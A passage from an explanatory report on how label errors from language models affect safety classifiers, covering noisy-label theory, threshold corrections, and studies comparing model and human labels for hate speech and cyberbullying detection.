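3. Score the text 1 if the model matched at least as well as the person, and 0 if not.
4. Average the scores over all the texts, then repeat with each of the other people set aside and average again.

The score estimates how often the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen expert. Ties count in the model's favor, so easy texts raise the score. If the model and all the experts had given the same labels to 35 of the 50 texts, the model would have scored at least 0.70 however it labeled the other 15.

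Chua and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku and used their majority vote as the final label. The models' kappas with the human consensus were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68, but with 50 texts these differences are meaningless. If the researchers calculated the kappas on the same texts they had used to choose the models, the values are also slightly too high, because a model that scored well by chance was more likely to be chosen.

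The researchers then translated the Singlish texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and gave each translation the label of the original. This keeps the labels consistent, but it assumes that the translations are as harmful as the originals and that speakers of all four languages would judge them alike. Chat models often soften abusive text when they translate it, so the researchers showed the translating model examples that language experts had approved. On a five-point scale, experts rated a sample of the Chinese and Malay translations within 0.2 points of human-approved ones.

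An automatic measure of similarity in meaning gave expert-approved Tamil translations only 30.8 out of 100, compared with 66.6 for Chinese and 72.9 for Malay. The tool probably handled Tamil poorly, so someone building a classifier in such a language may have to doubt the automatic quality checks as well as the labels.

### How much a few raters can show

One fluent speaker is enough to show that a model misread a text, such as by missing that "ceca" is a slur, but measuring how often such errors happen takes a larger sample. Establishing what a culture considers harmful takes many more people. If seven of ten raters mark a text as harmful, the share of the population that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. Zhao and colleagues had ten raters per text, which is too few to tell whether a culture considers a contested text harmful.

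The choice of annotators matters too. The annotators in IndicSafe were employees of the company that ran the study and spoke English and an Indic language, and the Bangla reference labels came from three graduate students. Their views may differ from those of people who speak only Nepali or who left school early. Zhao and colleagues selected raters by language but do not mention selecting them by country, so a Spanish speaker from Mexico could have judged texts written for Spain. This matters less when raters apply a written rule.

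Foo and Khoo's 95 workers matched the make-up of Singapore's population, so they have the best claim to represent a society. Yet on nearly half of the texts, three workers did not share the same view. A label is therefore not wrong simply because it departs from "the Singaporean view" of a text. English-speaking raters also disagree about safety, so this division is not peculiar to Singapore.

Even a representative panel can leave most judgments about a slur to people it doesn't target. Indian residents make up about 9% of Singapore's population, so if workers are assigned to texts at random, about three in four texts that use "ceca" will go to three people from other groups. Chance and Chang avoided this by having members of the targeted community judge each slur. Most languages have no comparable labels, and in those languages a model that agrees with the majority may still disagree with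 the people the text insults.

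## How does label noise become false positives and false negatives?

A classifier learns how often texts of a certain kind are labeled "harmful" and judges new texts accordingly. One wrong label therefore does little damage if most similar texts are labeled correctly. But if the labeling model makes the same mistake on most of them, the classifier learns the mistake.

### How label errors move the threshold

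Let a be the chance that the labeling model marks a safe text as harmful, and b the chance that it marks a harmful text as safe. Assume for now that both rates are the same for every text. Let p be the probability that a text is harmful, given only the words the classifier sees. For a question about the capital of France, p is close to 0. For "I know where you park", which could be a threat or a joke between friends, p might be 0.5, meaning that half of such messages are harmful.

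Among texts with the same p, a share p is harmful, and the labeling model marks 1 − b of those as harmful. The remaining 1 − p are safe, and it marks a of those as harmful. The share of these texts that end up with the label "harmful", q, is therefore

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

A classifier that trains on enough of these labels learns q, because it never sees the correct ones. If it flags a text whenever q is above 0.5, it flags the text whenever

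p > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) proved this result in *Learning with Noisy Labels* for errors that depend only on whether a text is harmful. The result requires a + b to be less than 1. If a + b were exactly 1, safe and harmful texts would get the label "harmful" equally often, so the labels would contain no information about which texts are harmful.

Perfect labels give a threshold of 0.5. The threshold falls if a is larger than b and rises if b is larger than a. Suppose the labeling model flags 10% of safe texts (a) and misses 2% of harmful ones (b). The threshold is then 0.40 / 0.88, or 0.45, so the classifier flags a text with a 48% chance of being harmful, even though the text is more likely to be safe. If the labeling model instead flags 2% of safe texts and misses 20% of harmful ones, the threshold is 0.48 / 0.78, or 0.62, and the classifier lets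 through a text with a 60% chance of being harmful.

A classifier trained on GPT-5-mini's HateBench labels would over-flag. In Becker and colleagues' study, the model labeled about 18% of non-hateful texts as hateful (a) and about 8% of hateful texts as non-hateful (b). These error rates lower the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.43.

A labeling model can raise the threshold even when it flags far too many texts. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, labeled 1,251,487 comments on news articles. It flagged 65.1% of the comments that were toxic according to the reference labels and 18.8% of those that were not. Since it flagged 22.3% of all comments, these rates imply that about 7.6% were toxic, so Haiku flagged about three times as many comments as were toxic. The threshold was still 0.67 because it depends on the error rate within each group, and Haiku missed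 a larger share of the toxic comments (b = 0.35) than it wrongly flagged of the others (a = 0.19). If its errors were random, a classifier trained on its labels would flag too few doubtful comments.

The shift affects only doubtful texts as long as a and b are both below 0.5, because a text that is certainly safe then scores a, which is below 0.5, and a text that is certainly harmful scores 1 − b, which is above 0.5. How much harm the shift does therefore depends on how many texts lie between the old and new thresholds.

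### Moving the threshold back

A builder who knows a and b can undo the shift. Setting p to 0.5 in the formula for q gives the score that a text with an even chance of being harmful will receive:

corrected threshold = (1 + a − b) / 2

| Labels | a | b | The classifier flags if p is above | Corrected threshold on its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, too strict | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
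| Invented, too lenient | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini on HateBench | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku on news comments | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

Natarajan and colleagues show that a builder can get the same effect during training by weighting mistakes on the two labels differently. On a synthetic dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

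The correction works because q rises whenever p rises, as long as a + b is below 1. Random errors therefore leave the texts in the right order, with those more likely to be harmful scoring higher. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random safe one. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that a classifier that maximizes the AUC on the noisy labels also maximizes it on the correct ones, so a builder can train a good ranking without knowing a or b.

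The errors still compress all scores into the range from a to 1 − b, which is 0.18 to 0.92 for the HateBench labels. This shrinks the difference between any two texts' scores by about a quarter, so the classifier needs more examples to detect it.

Menon and colleagues prove that the balanced error, the average of the false positive and false negative rates, has the same immunity to noise. But a classifier minimizes the balanced error by flagging every text more likely than average to be harmful. On a platform where 1% of messages are harmful, it would flag messages with a 2% chance of being harmful, which few operators would accept.

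For any other threshold, the builder usually has to estimate a and b. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes this step as the bottleneck of most earlier corrections and proposes a training method that avoids it. The builder can estimate the rates by having experts label a sample. With 300 safe and 300 harmful texts, an estimate of a = 0.10 is uncertain by about ±0.03, and the corrected threshold by about ±0.02, which is accurate enough for most purposes. Menon and colleagues also describe a method that needs no expert labels. If the data contains some texts that are certainly safe and some that are certainly harmful, the classifier's lowest score is an estimate of a, and its highest score is an estimate of 1 − b.

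### Errors that depend on the text

All of this assumes that a and b are the same for every text, and for model labels they are not. GPT-5-mini, for example, made far more errors on texts about Asian people than on texts about Christians. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, therefore let both rates vary with the text x:

q(x) = a(x) + (1 − a(x) − b(x)) p(x)

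The formula looks the same, but each kind of text now has its own threshold. The following invented example has four kinds of message, two of them always safe and two always harmful:

| Kind of message | Correct label | Share the labeling model gets wrong | Score the classifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday messages | Safe | 2% | 0.02 |
| Threats quoted in order to report them | Safe | 70% | 0.70 |
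| Open threats | Harmful | 5% | 0.95 |
| Threats disguised as jokes | Harmful | 60% | 0.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags threats quoted by people reporting abuse and misses disguised threats. Raising the threshold to 0.75 clears the quoted threats but still misses the disguised ones. Lowering it to 0.35 catches the disguised threats but still flags the quoted ones. No threshold gets both right because the classifier scores the quoted threats higher than the disguised ones. Estimating the error rates from the lowest and highest scores doesn't help either. This gives estimates of 0.02 for a and 0.05 for b, which don't reflect the errors on quoted or disguised threats.

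The classifier can also exaggerate its labeling model's mistakes. In the example, the labeling model flagged 70% of the quoted threats, but the classifier flags all of them, because each one gets a score of 0.70. If the labeling model had flagged 40%, the classifier would have flagged none. Errors that affect less than half of a kind of text tend to disappear in training, while errors that affect more than half tend to spread to all of it.

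More data makes this worse when the labeling model is wrong more than half the time. If the training set contains only 20 quoted threats, there is about a 5% chance that no more than half of them are labeled "harmful", and the classifier might then learn the correct verdict. With 2,000 quoted threats, that chance is practically zero, and the classifier's score will be very close to 0.70.

What counts as a kind of text depends on the classifier. Strictly speaking, a labeling model that always gives the same verdict on the same text makes no random errors. In the notation above, a(x) + b(x) equals 1 for every text because the verdict depends only on the text, so the theorems no longer apply. With unlimited data, a classifier that can tell all texts apart would reproduce the labeling model's verdicts, including its errors. A small classifier can't tell some mislabeled texts from similar texts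 that are correctly labeled, so it averages their labels, and the errors behave as if they were random. The same labels can therefore contain more systematic error for a large classifier than for a small one.

Even a single word can change a labeling model's error rate. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), four models labeled HateCheck, a test for hate speech detectors that includes sentence templates with a slot for the target group. Their balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus the balanced error, was between 0.953 and 0.966, so a + b was at most about 0.09. If the errors were random, the threshold would stay between 0.45 and 0.55. But changing only the group's name reversed Hy4's label on 10.5% of the hateful templates, DeepSeek's on 6.2%, GLM's on 2.2% and MiniMax's on 0.9%, a rate too small to distinguish from zero. A reversal rate of 10% is probably too low to make a classifier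 ignore hate against a whole group. But the classifier could still learn to ignore one type of insult against one particular group if the labeling model usually misses that combination.

Error rates that vary with the text are not always harmful. Menon et al. (2016) prove that a threshold of 0.5 remains correct if, for each text, the labeling model is equally likely to err in either direction and errs less than half the time. The error rate can then be 5% on one kind of text and 40% on another.

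The guarantee covers only the 0.5 threshold, and safety teams often choose a different one. Suppose a builder wants to flag messages about suicide whenever p is above 0.2, because a missed message does more harm than a false alarm. If one kind of text has a 5% label error rate in both directions, a p of 0.2 becomes a score of 0.23. If another kind has a 40% error rate in both directions, it becomes 0.44, and even a completely safe text scores 0.40. A threshold of 0.23 would therefore flag every text of the second kind. The paper also shows that F1 has no such guarantee.

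Errors on borderline items are easier to handle. If a labeling model errs most often on texts with p near 0.5, and about equally in both directions, the scores still rise with p, and the builder can find a suitable threshold with a small set of trusted labels. But ambiguity explains only part of the errors, since most of the mismatches Nakamura and colleagues found were on texts that two people had labeled the same way.

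### Real and simulated errors

Researchers usually study label noise by changing some labels at random in a well-labeled dataset and measuring how much worse the classifier gets. This can underestimate the damage from a language model's labeling errors. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random changes with concentrated ones. Their classifier chooses one of several options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. It was 86.9% accurate when trained on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labeled.

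When Khan and Misri changed 10% of the labels to a random wrong option, they found no measurable effect on the classifier's performance. Changing 20% lowered performance by 3.4 percentage points, or by 7.4 points when the new label was the option that the classifier most often confused with the right one. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers used the test data to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. But real disagreements between models also seem to be concentrated on these options. A second language model labeled the test items independently, and in 16 of the 33 cases where it chose a different option, it chose the confusable one.

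The classifier's average confidence also fell below its accuracy in every run with changed labels. The formula for q predicts this, because label errors move the scores away from 0 and 1.

*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared real labeling errors with simulated ones. The task was to find the names of people, organizations and places in 5,885 sentences from news articles. The researchers collected several sets of labels for the same sentences, including one from GPT-3.5, and made a simulated copy of each. Each copy confused each pair of categories as often as the original did, but placed the errors on random words. For example, a crowd worker made the understandable mistake of labeling "Swiss" as a place, while the simulation labeled "Grand Prix" as a place.

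The model trained on correct labels had an F1 of 94.0. F1 fell to 62.6 with GPT-3.5's labels and to 68.6 with the simulated copy, although the copy contained slightly more errors. Across six sources of labels, real errors lowered F1 by an average of 2.5 points more than simulated ones. The exception was a set of labels from hand-written rules and older models, where the simulated errors lowered F1 more.

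The model also learned real errors faster than simulated ones. With simulated errors, its predictions early in training matched the correct labels better than the noisy ones it was training on, whereas with real errors they matched the noisy labels better from the start. We would expect this if real errors follow learnable patterns, while random ones have to be memorized one at a time. It also means that stopping training early does little to prevent a model from learning a labeler's mistakes.

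Training methods designed for noisy labels helped little. On GPT-3.5's labels, the best of six methods reached an F1 of 65.3, and its results varied a lot between runs. Training only on the sentences that GPT-3.5 had labeled entirely correctly gave 75.7, but a builder can't select those without knowing the correct labels.

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained BERT, a small classifier, to choose which of nine relations holds between two words in a sentence. BERT reached 65.1% accuracy when half of its training labels were changed at random, but only 41.0% when half were changed in a fixed pattern, always to one particular wrong relation. The paper also trained BERT on ten sets of labels from language models. The best of these ten classifiers reached only 61.6%, even though six of the sets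 came from models that were right more than half the time on the test data.

These results don't transfer directly to safety labels. A task with nine options has eight wrong ones, so random errors spread out and the right label remains the most common by far. With only "safe" and "harmful", each example has one wrong label, and flipping half of the labels at random would leave nothing to learn. Random noise is therefore more damaging in safety data than these experiments suggest. The two studies of real errors also used old models, and newer ones would make fewer mistakes. The finding most likely to carry over is that a classifier learns a labeling model's real mistakes more easily than random ones, because that finding depends on the errors having a pattern, not on their number.

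Simulations of label noise can be more realistic if they use actual disagreements between annotators. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents a benchmark for detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. One version of its training data uses a randomly chosen annotator's label wherever that person disagreed with the final label, as if the annotator had been poorly trained. The paper includes random label changes only for comparison.

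### When a classifier is more accurate than its labeling model

A classifier can be more accurate than the model that labeled its training data, because training averages out random errors. If a labeling model wrongly flags a random 10% of 10,000 harmless cooking questions, a classifier trained on those labels gives each question a score of about 0.10 and correctly flags none of them.

Ye and colleagues found that a classifier can be more or less accurate than the model that labeled its training data. On the task with nine relations, the labeling models were right 41% to 58% of the time, and the classifier was more accurate than its labeling model in nine of ten comparisons. For example, it reached 60.3% accuracy with labels from a version of Llama 3.1 that was right on 52.7% of the test data. On three other tasks, the labeling models were right 74% to 96% of the time, and the classifier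 was more accurate in only one of five comparisons. In the worst case, it reached 77.7% with labels from a model that scored 84.0%.

Several of these differences are smaller than one point and could be chance, but the pattern makes sense. Averaging can remove many errors when the labels are poor, but when they are good, the small classifier's own mistakes outweigh the little that averaging gains. Safety labels from a current model are probably closer to good labels on ordinary messages. Models make many more errors on disguised requests or reclaimed slurs, but averaging could help there only if the errors were scattered, and the evidence so far suggests that many are not.

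### A million messages

Small changes in the false positive rate matter a great deal when harmful messages are rare. Take a platform with a million messages, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of them flags 9,000 harmful messages. The number of safe messages it flags depends on its false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Harmful messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | Precision |
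|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

An increase of three percentage points more than doubles the number of wrong flags and halves the share of flags that are correct. The calculation assumes that every message has one correct label and that the classifier's error rates are the same on the platform as in testing.

It also holds the share of harmful messages caught at 90%, although a lower threshold would catch a few more, depending on the training data. Suppose half of the training texts were harmful and label errors moved the threshold from 0.5 to 0.43, as in the HateBench case. In training, a text that scored 0.5 was equally likely to be safe or harmful. On the platform, safe messages are 99 times as common as harmful ones, so a text with that score has only a 1% chance of being harmful, and one that scored 0.43 has about a 0.8% chance. If the shift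 raised the false positive rate from 2% to 5%, the classifier would catch between 230 and 300 more harmful messages and wrongly flag 29,700 more safe ones. This assumes that safe and harmful messages on the platform resemble those in the training data. Moving the threshold back to 0.5 would undo the change.

Systematic error could also add 29,700 wrong flags if 3% of the safe messages quoted threats in order to report them and the classifier had learned to flag all such messages. Every one of those flags would be on a message from someone reporting abuse, and changing the threshold to remove them would also let real threats through.

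Missed harm changes these figures much less. Suppose threats disguised as jokes make up a tenth of the harmful messages, and the classifier used to catch them but misses them all after training on the new labels. It then misses 2,000 harmful messages instead of 1,000, but at a false positive rate of 2% its precision drops only from 31% to 29%. Moderators who review only flagged messages would see none of the additional 1,000.

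## What happens when a classifier is trained on model labels instead of human ones?

Researchers can measure the effect of model labels directly by training the same classifier once on human labels and once on model labels, then scoring both versions on new texts that people have labeled. Few studies of harmful content do this. The most thorough is the German TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, who trained small classifiers to find comments hostile to immigrants.

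### The German TikTok experiment

Six crowd workers labeled 5,000 comments. The researchers set aside the 1,200 that had several labels each and used the majority vote as the reference label. The other 3,800 had one label each and became the human training set. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labeled the same 3,800 comments and then the rest of the immigration-related pool, for a training set of 24,774 comments.

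The researchers trained four encoders on each set of labels, three built for German and one (xlm-r-base) for 100 languages. They trained each encoder ten times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. They tested the encoders on about 1,020 of the 1,200 reference comments and used the rest to decide when to stop training. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hostile comments and the F1 for all other comments.

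| Training labels | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 3,800 Qwen3.5 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

On the same 3,800 comments, GPT-5.2's labels were about as good for training as the human ones, and Qwen3.5's were slightly worse. With all 24,774 labels, GPT-5.2's beat the human labels on three encoders by 0.024 to 0.045 macro-F1, while Qwen3.5's roughly matched them. According to the paper's abstract, both models' labels outperform human ones, but by macro-F1 only GPT-5.2's clearly do.

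On german-bert, human labels produced a higher average score than model labels, 0.740 against 0.718, but one bad run on the model labels could explain the gap. A classifier that marks every comment as not hostile scores 0.44 on this test. If one of the ten runs ended that way, the other nine averaged about 0.75. The spread of scores fits this explanation, since the standard deviation was 0.053 across the 40 runs on GPT-5.2's full set of labels and 0.018 for Qwen3.5, and a single run at 0.44 would produce almost exactly that difference. This is an inference from the published averages, not proof that such a run occurred.

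The gaps between label sources are small for a test of this size. The ten runs vary the training but use the same 1,020 test comments, about 220 of them hostile. A different sample could widen or narrow a gap of 0.02.

The human labels were also the cheapest kind, with only one worker labeling each training comment. Agreement between two workers had a kappa of only 0.47. In the main round, the strictest worker marked 37% of comments as hostile and the most lenient 16%, so the human training set mixed six different standards. The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 can replace a single crowd worker per comment, but not that it can replace the majority vote of three.

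### What the labels cost

Hakimi and colleagues put the cost at $316 for the 3,800 human labels and about $29 for the 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2. If the human labels are priced per label instead of per comment, they cost $416, about $190 for the training labels and $220 for the test labels. A builder who trains on model labels still has to pay people for the test labels, so the total falls to about $250, a saving of 40%.

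Builders can also save money by having people label fewer comments. In active learning, the classifier repeatedly picks the comments that would improve it most, such as those it is least sure about, and people label only those. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of picking comments and stopped at 530 labels, which cost $44. Classifiers trained on comments picked by uncertainty had a macro-F1 between 0.703 and 0.714, which was lower than training on all 3,800 human labels with every encoder. None of the four methods reliably beat picking comments at random. The topic filter had already removed most irrelevant comments, so a random sample was useful.

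### False positives and confident errors

All the classifiers made more false positives than false negatives. On average, those trained on human labels made 2.13 false positives per false negative, compared with 2.15 for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 3.23 for those trained on Qwen3.5's. The classifiers trained on Qwen3.5's labels wrongly flagged 148 to 170 test comments and missed 49 to 61 hostile ones, while those trained on human labels wrongly flagged 118 to 150 and missed about 65 to 77.

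Training on GPT-5.2's labels did not cause extra false positives, even though the model was stricter than the workers. On the 5,000 comments that people labeled, the workers marked 22.8% as hostile, GPT-5.2 marked 28.1% and Qwen3.5 37.3%. The training method may have offset some of this strictness. The researchers gave mistakes on the rarer label more weight to compensate for the shortage of hostile examples, so a training set with more "hostile" labels got a smaller correction. The same weighting probably explains why even the classifiers trained on human labels leaned towards false positives.

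The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. The table gives the share of errors that each classifier made with more than 90% confidence, as a range over the four encoders:

| Training labels | Average confidence on errors | Errors with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 human | 0.63–0.70 | 2–14% |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 | 0.69–0.75 | 11–30% |
| 24,774 Qwen3.5 | 0.72–0.80 | 21–39% |

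Suppose a platform sends human reviewers every comment on which its classifier is less than 90% confident. Out of 200 classifier errors, reviewers would never see between 4 and 28 if the classifier was trained on human labels, between 22 and 60 if it was trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and between 42 and 78 if it was trained on Qwen3.5's.

Hakimi and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to model labels in general, because it also appeared when they changed the prompt or turned off Qwen3.5's reasoning. But their comparison used 24,774 model labels and 3,800 human ones, and a larger training set can make a classifier more confident regardless of who labeled it. The consistency of the labels probably contributes too. When six workers apply different standards to similar comments, the classifier learns scores nearer the middle, whereas if one model makes the same mistake on similar comments,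 the classifier learns to make that mistake with a high score.

A builder could reduce the problem by reviewing a fixed share of comments, such as the 20% with the lowest confidence scores, instead of every comment below a fixed threshold. That would help if wrong labels still had lower scores than correct ones, which the published figures don't show.

### One question or two

These results depend on the two-question prompt, which asks whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays these groups negatively. When the researchers asked for a single verdict instead, "anti-immigrant" or "not anti-immigrant", GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of the pool as hostile, up from 21.8%. Its agreement with the workers' majority on the 1,200 reference comments fell from 84.4% to 77.3%, and nearly all the additional errors were false positives.

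The drop in label quality made the classifiers worse. With 3,800 labels, the two-question prompt gave a higher macro-F1 than the one-question prompt on every encoder, by 0.018 to 0.050. With 24,774 labels, the scores differed by at most 0.021, and the one-question prompt scored higher on german-bert. Classifiers trained on the one-question labels also needed a higher threshold, between 0.55 and 0.65, as the threshold formula predicts for a labeling model that over-flags.

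The paper's explanation is that a model asked a single question calls a comment hostile if it mentions immigration and sounds angry, without checking whom the anger is aimed at. Separate questions make the model consider the target. In one comment, a man who calls himself a foreigner writes that in 50 years he was never unemployed and never received a cent. All six workers answered yes to the question about immigrants and no to the one about negative portrayal, and GPT-5.2's final label matched theirs.

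However, the two prompts differed in more than the number of questions. The one-question prompt defined "anti-immigrant" to include opposition to immigration policies, so a model that flagged criticism of a policy was following its instructions. The two-question prompt used the workers' own German guidelines, which cover how immigrants themselves are portrayed, and it required a sentence of reasoning for each answer. The gain could have come from any of these changes. Qwen3.5 still over-flagged with the two-question prompt, marking 30.6% of the pool as hostile. Without its step-by-step reasoning, it marked 32.0%, and the classifiers' scores changed by at most 0.008.

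People also agreed with each other more when they answered two questions instead of one. Ten workers in a single-question pilot reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.175. With two questions, a new group reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 in its pilot and 0.43 in the main round. Part of this rise comes from selection, because the researchers dropped two of the eight new workers, one for failing attention checks and the other for agreeing too little with the rest.

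### Errors by topic

The similar averages conceal large differences between topics. Hakimi and colleagues used a program to sort the comments into 22 topics and compared how often people and models marked the comments in each as hostile. Six of the topics show the range:

| Topic | Comments | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
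| Welfare and economic competition | 293 | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Merkel, her party and 2015 | 218 | 18% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Hostility towards a person | 213 | 13% | 35% | 16% | 40% |
| Border control | 51 | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Islam | 38 | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |
| Rejection ("go away" and the like) | 22 | 4% | 36% | 4% | 41% |

The two-question prompt almost eliminated GPT-5.2's over-flagging on welfare, personal hostility and rejection, but not on border control, where neither model got close to the human rate with any prompt. Hakimi and colleagues think the models infer hostility to immigrants from words about borders, whatever the writer's stance, because those words so often appear alongside a negative tone. Many of the flagged comments were aimed at politicians, such as a question about who had caused the events of 2015, when Germany opened its border to refugees.

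The guidelines may partly explain the disagreement. They list demands for stricter borders as a form of negative portrayal, so a model that flags such a demand is applying the rule literally, while the workers may have applied it more loosely. The workers also disagreed with one another. On the 13 border comments with several human labels, two workers gave the same verdict only 61% of the time, which is close to the rate expected by chance. Some of the models' 82% and 88% is surely over-flagging, but 33% is an unreliable estimate of the correct rate.

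The paper identifies border control as the one topic that every model and prompt over-flags heavily. Comments about Angela Merkel and 2015 deserve as much attention, because they received more extra flags from GPT-5.2. With the two-question prompt, it flagged 39% of them, about twice the human rate. Because the topic is larger, this amounts to about 46 extra flags, compared with 25 for border control. Comments on both topics blamed politicians for letting immigrants in.

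A model can flag about the same share of comments as people do without flagging the same comments. Of the 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 flagged 63% when asked two questions and people flagged 66%, but they agreed on only half, no better than chance at those rates. When asked the single question, GPT-5.2 flagged far more comments than people did but agreed with them on 68%.

A separate check supports the finding that Qwen3.5 labels too many comments as hostile. An expert relabeled 120 of the reference comments without seeing the workers' labels, and agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3% of them but with Qwen3.5 on only 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had marked a comment as hostile and the expert had not. According to the expert's notes, some of these comments were too short to show that they were about immigrants, and others took a hard line on policy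 without insulting anyone.

Classifiers made some errors regardless of who labeled the training data. One comment reads, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an emoji that signals sarcasm and the word *Leitkultur*. The word, which is politically charged in Germany, means a "leading culture" to which immigrants should adapt. The writer could be mocking either the idea of a leading culture or tolerance. The classifiers got this comment wrong in at least nine of ten runs with each of the three sources of labels. Their confidence was 0.88 with human labels, 0.94 with GPT-5.2's and 0.92 with Qwen3.5's, so reviewers who checked only low-confidence comments would probably never see it.

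### How far the test can be trusted

To get enough hostile examples, Hakimi and colleagues chose the 5,000 reference comments so that 40% were ones GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile with the one-question prompt, compared with 30.2% in the pool. This made comments that people would call hostile but GPT-5.2 had marked as harmless less likely to be included. Based on the published rates, the one-question prompt missed about a fifth of the hostile comments in the pool, but only about a seventh of those in the sample. If the two-question prompt misses many of the same comments, the test makes GPT-5.2's labels look somewhat better than they are.

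This cannot explain the whole result. The workers labeled every comment from scratch and confirmed only 49% of the one-question prompt's "hostile" labels, so the sample also contains many of GPT-5.2's false positives. The researchers add that labels from Qwen3.5, which was not used to choose the sample, also did at least as well as human labels on most measures.

They also checked whether the majority vote distorted the comparison by hiding disagreement. In one version, a comment that two of three workers called hostile counted as 60% hostile. In another, the workers' reliability also affected the percentage. Both versions ranked the label sources in nearly the same order as before, with GPT-5.2's full set ahead of the human labels on the same three encoders. The test comments came from the same accounts and months as the training comments, so the study can't show how well either kind of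 classifier performs on a new political argument.

### Fourteen older tasks

GPT-5.2's labels did better in this role than those of earlier models. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, repeated 14 labeling tasks from published social science studies, such as finding speeches about immigration. GPT-4 labeled 1,000 texts for each task, and the researchers compared classifiers trained on these labels with classifiers trained on 1,000 human labels. The median scores for BERT were:

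| Training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The F1 scores are close, but the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels found more of the relevant texts, and about half of the texts it marked were false positives. While the researchers were refining their prompts, GPT-4's most common mistake was to mark texts because they contained words associated with the topic. It marked speeches as about immigration because they mentioned a foreign country, much as the newer models reacted to the word "border".

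Only two of the tasks were about harmful content, and one of these had almost no positive examples in its test set. On the other task, hate speech, BERT's F1 was 0.41 when trained on human labels and 0.21 when trained on GPT-4's. The classifier trained on GPT-4's labels had both lower precision and lower recall, so it was not simply stricter. Two other encoders also had much lower F1 on this task when trained on GPT-4's labels.

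Pangakis and Wolken then tested whether GPT-4's inconsistent labels were to blame. GPT-4 labeled each text three times, with some randomness in its output, and gave the same answer every time on about 85% of the texts. These consistent labels were much more accurate than the others. But removing the inconsistently labeled texts from the training data barely changed the average F1, which fell by 0.004. On hate speech, F1 fell from 0.28 to 0.21, which is the lower figure given above.

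The lack of improvement has two likely reasons. Training already averages out many random errors, and the mistakes GPT-4 made on all three runs stayed in the data. The researchers also discarded up to a fifth of their examples, including many of the borderline ones from which a classifier can learn most. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) similarly reports that removing suspected errors from the training data never improved the classifier's ranking of apps, because they made up under 1% of the data and removing them also removed useful information.

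### Cyberbullying

In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier small enough to run on a child's phone. They used 2,192 English WhatsApp messages from a role-play in which groups of pupils acted out bullying. Experts labeled about 30% of the messages harmful. The researchers trained BERT on messages with human labels, on the same messages with labels from three language models, and on conversations that the models had written and labeled. They tested every version on the same 439 human-labeled messages.

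| Training data | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real messages, human labels | 81.5% | 0.770 |
| Real messages, Llama 3.3 labels | 79.1% | 0.735 |
| Real messages, GPT-4o labels | 77.9% | 0.702 |
| Real messages, Grok 2 labels | 75.2% | 0.721 |
| Llama messages and labels (twice as many) | 75.8% | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o messages and labels | 70.2% | 0.451 |

The paper describes the 2.4-point gap between classifiers trained on human labels and on Llama's as small, and calls model labels a viable substitute. Accuracy is a generous measure here, because a classifier that marks every message as harmless is right on 69.7% of them, though its macro-F1 is 0.41. The classifier trained on conversations invented by GPT-4o did barely better than that, so it must have flagged very few messages. Invented conversations were a much poorer substitute than model labels on real messages.

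GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' on 83.1% of the test messages and Llama's on 80.4%, yet Llama's labels trained the better classifier. The gap is only 12 of 439 messages and could be chance. Even if it is real, a less accurate labeler can train a better classifier, because the effect of label errors depends on which messages are mislabeled as well as how many. Training on extra copies of the examples GPT-4o labeled "harmful" raised its classifier's macro-F1 from 0.702 to 0.725, which suggests that the classifier had been flagging too few messages.

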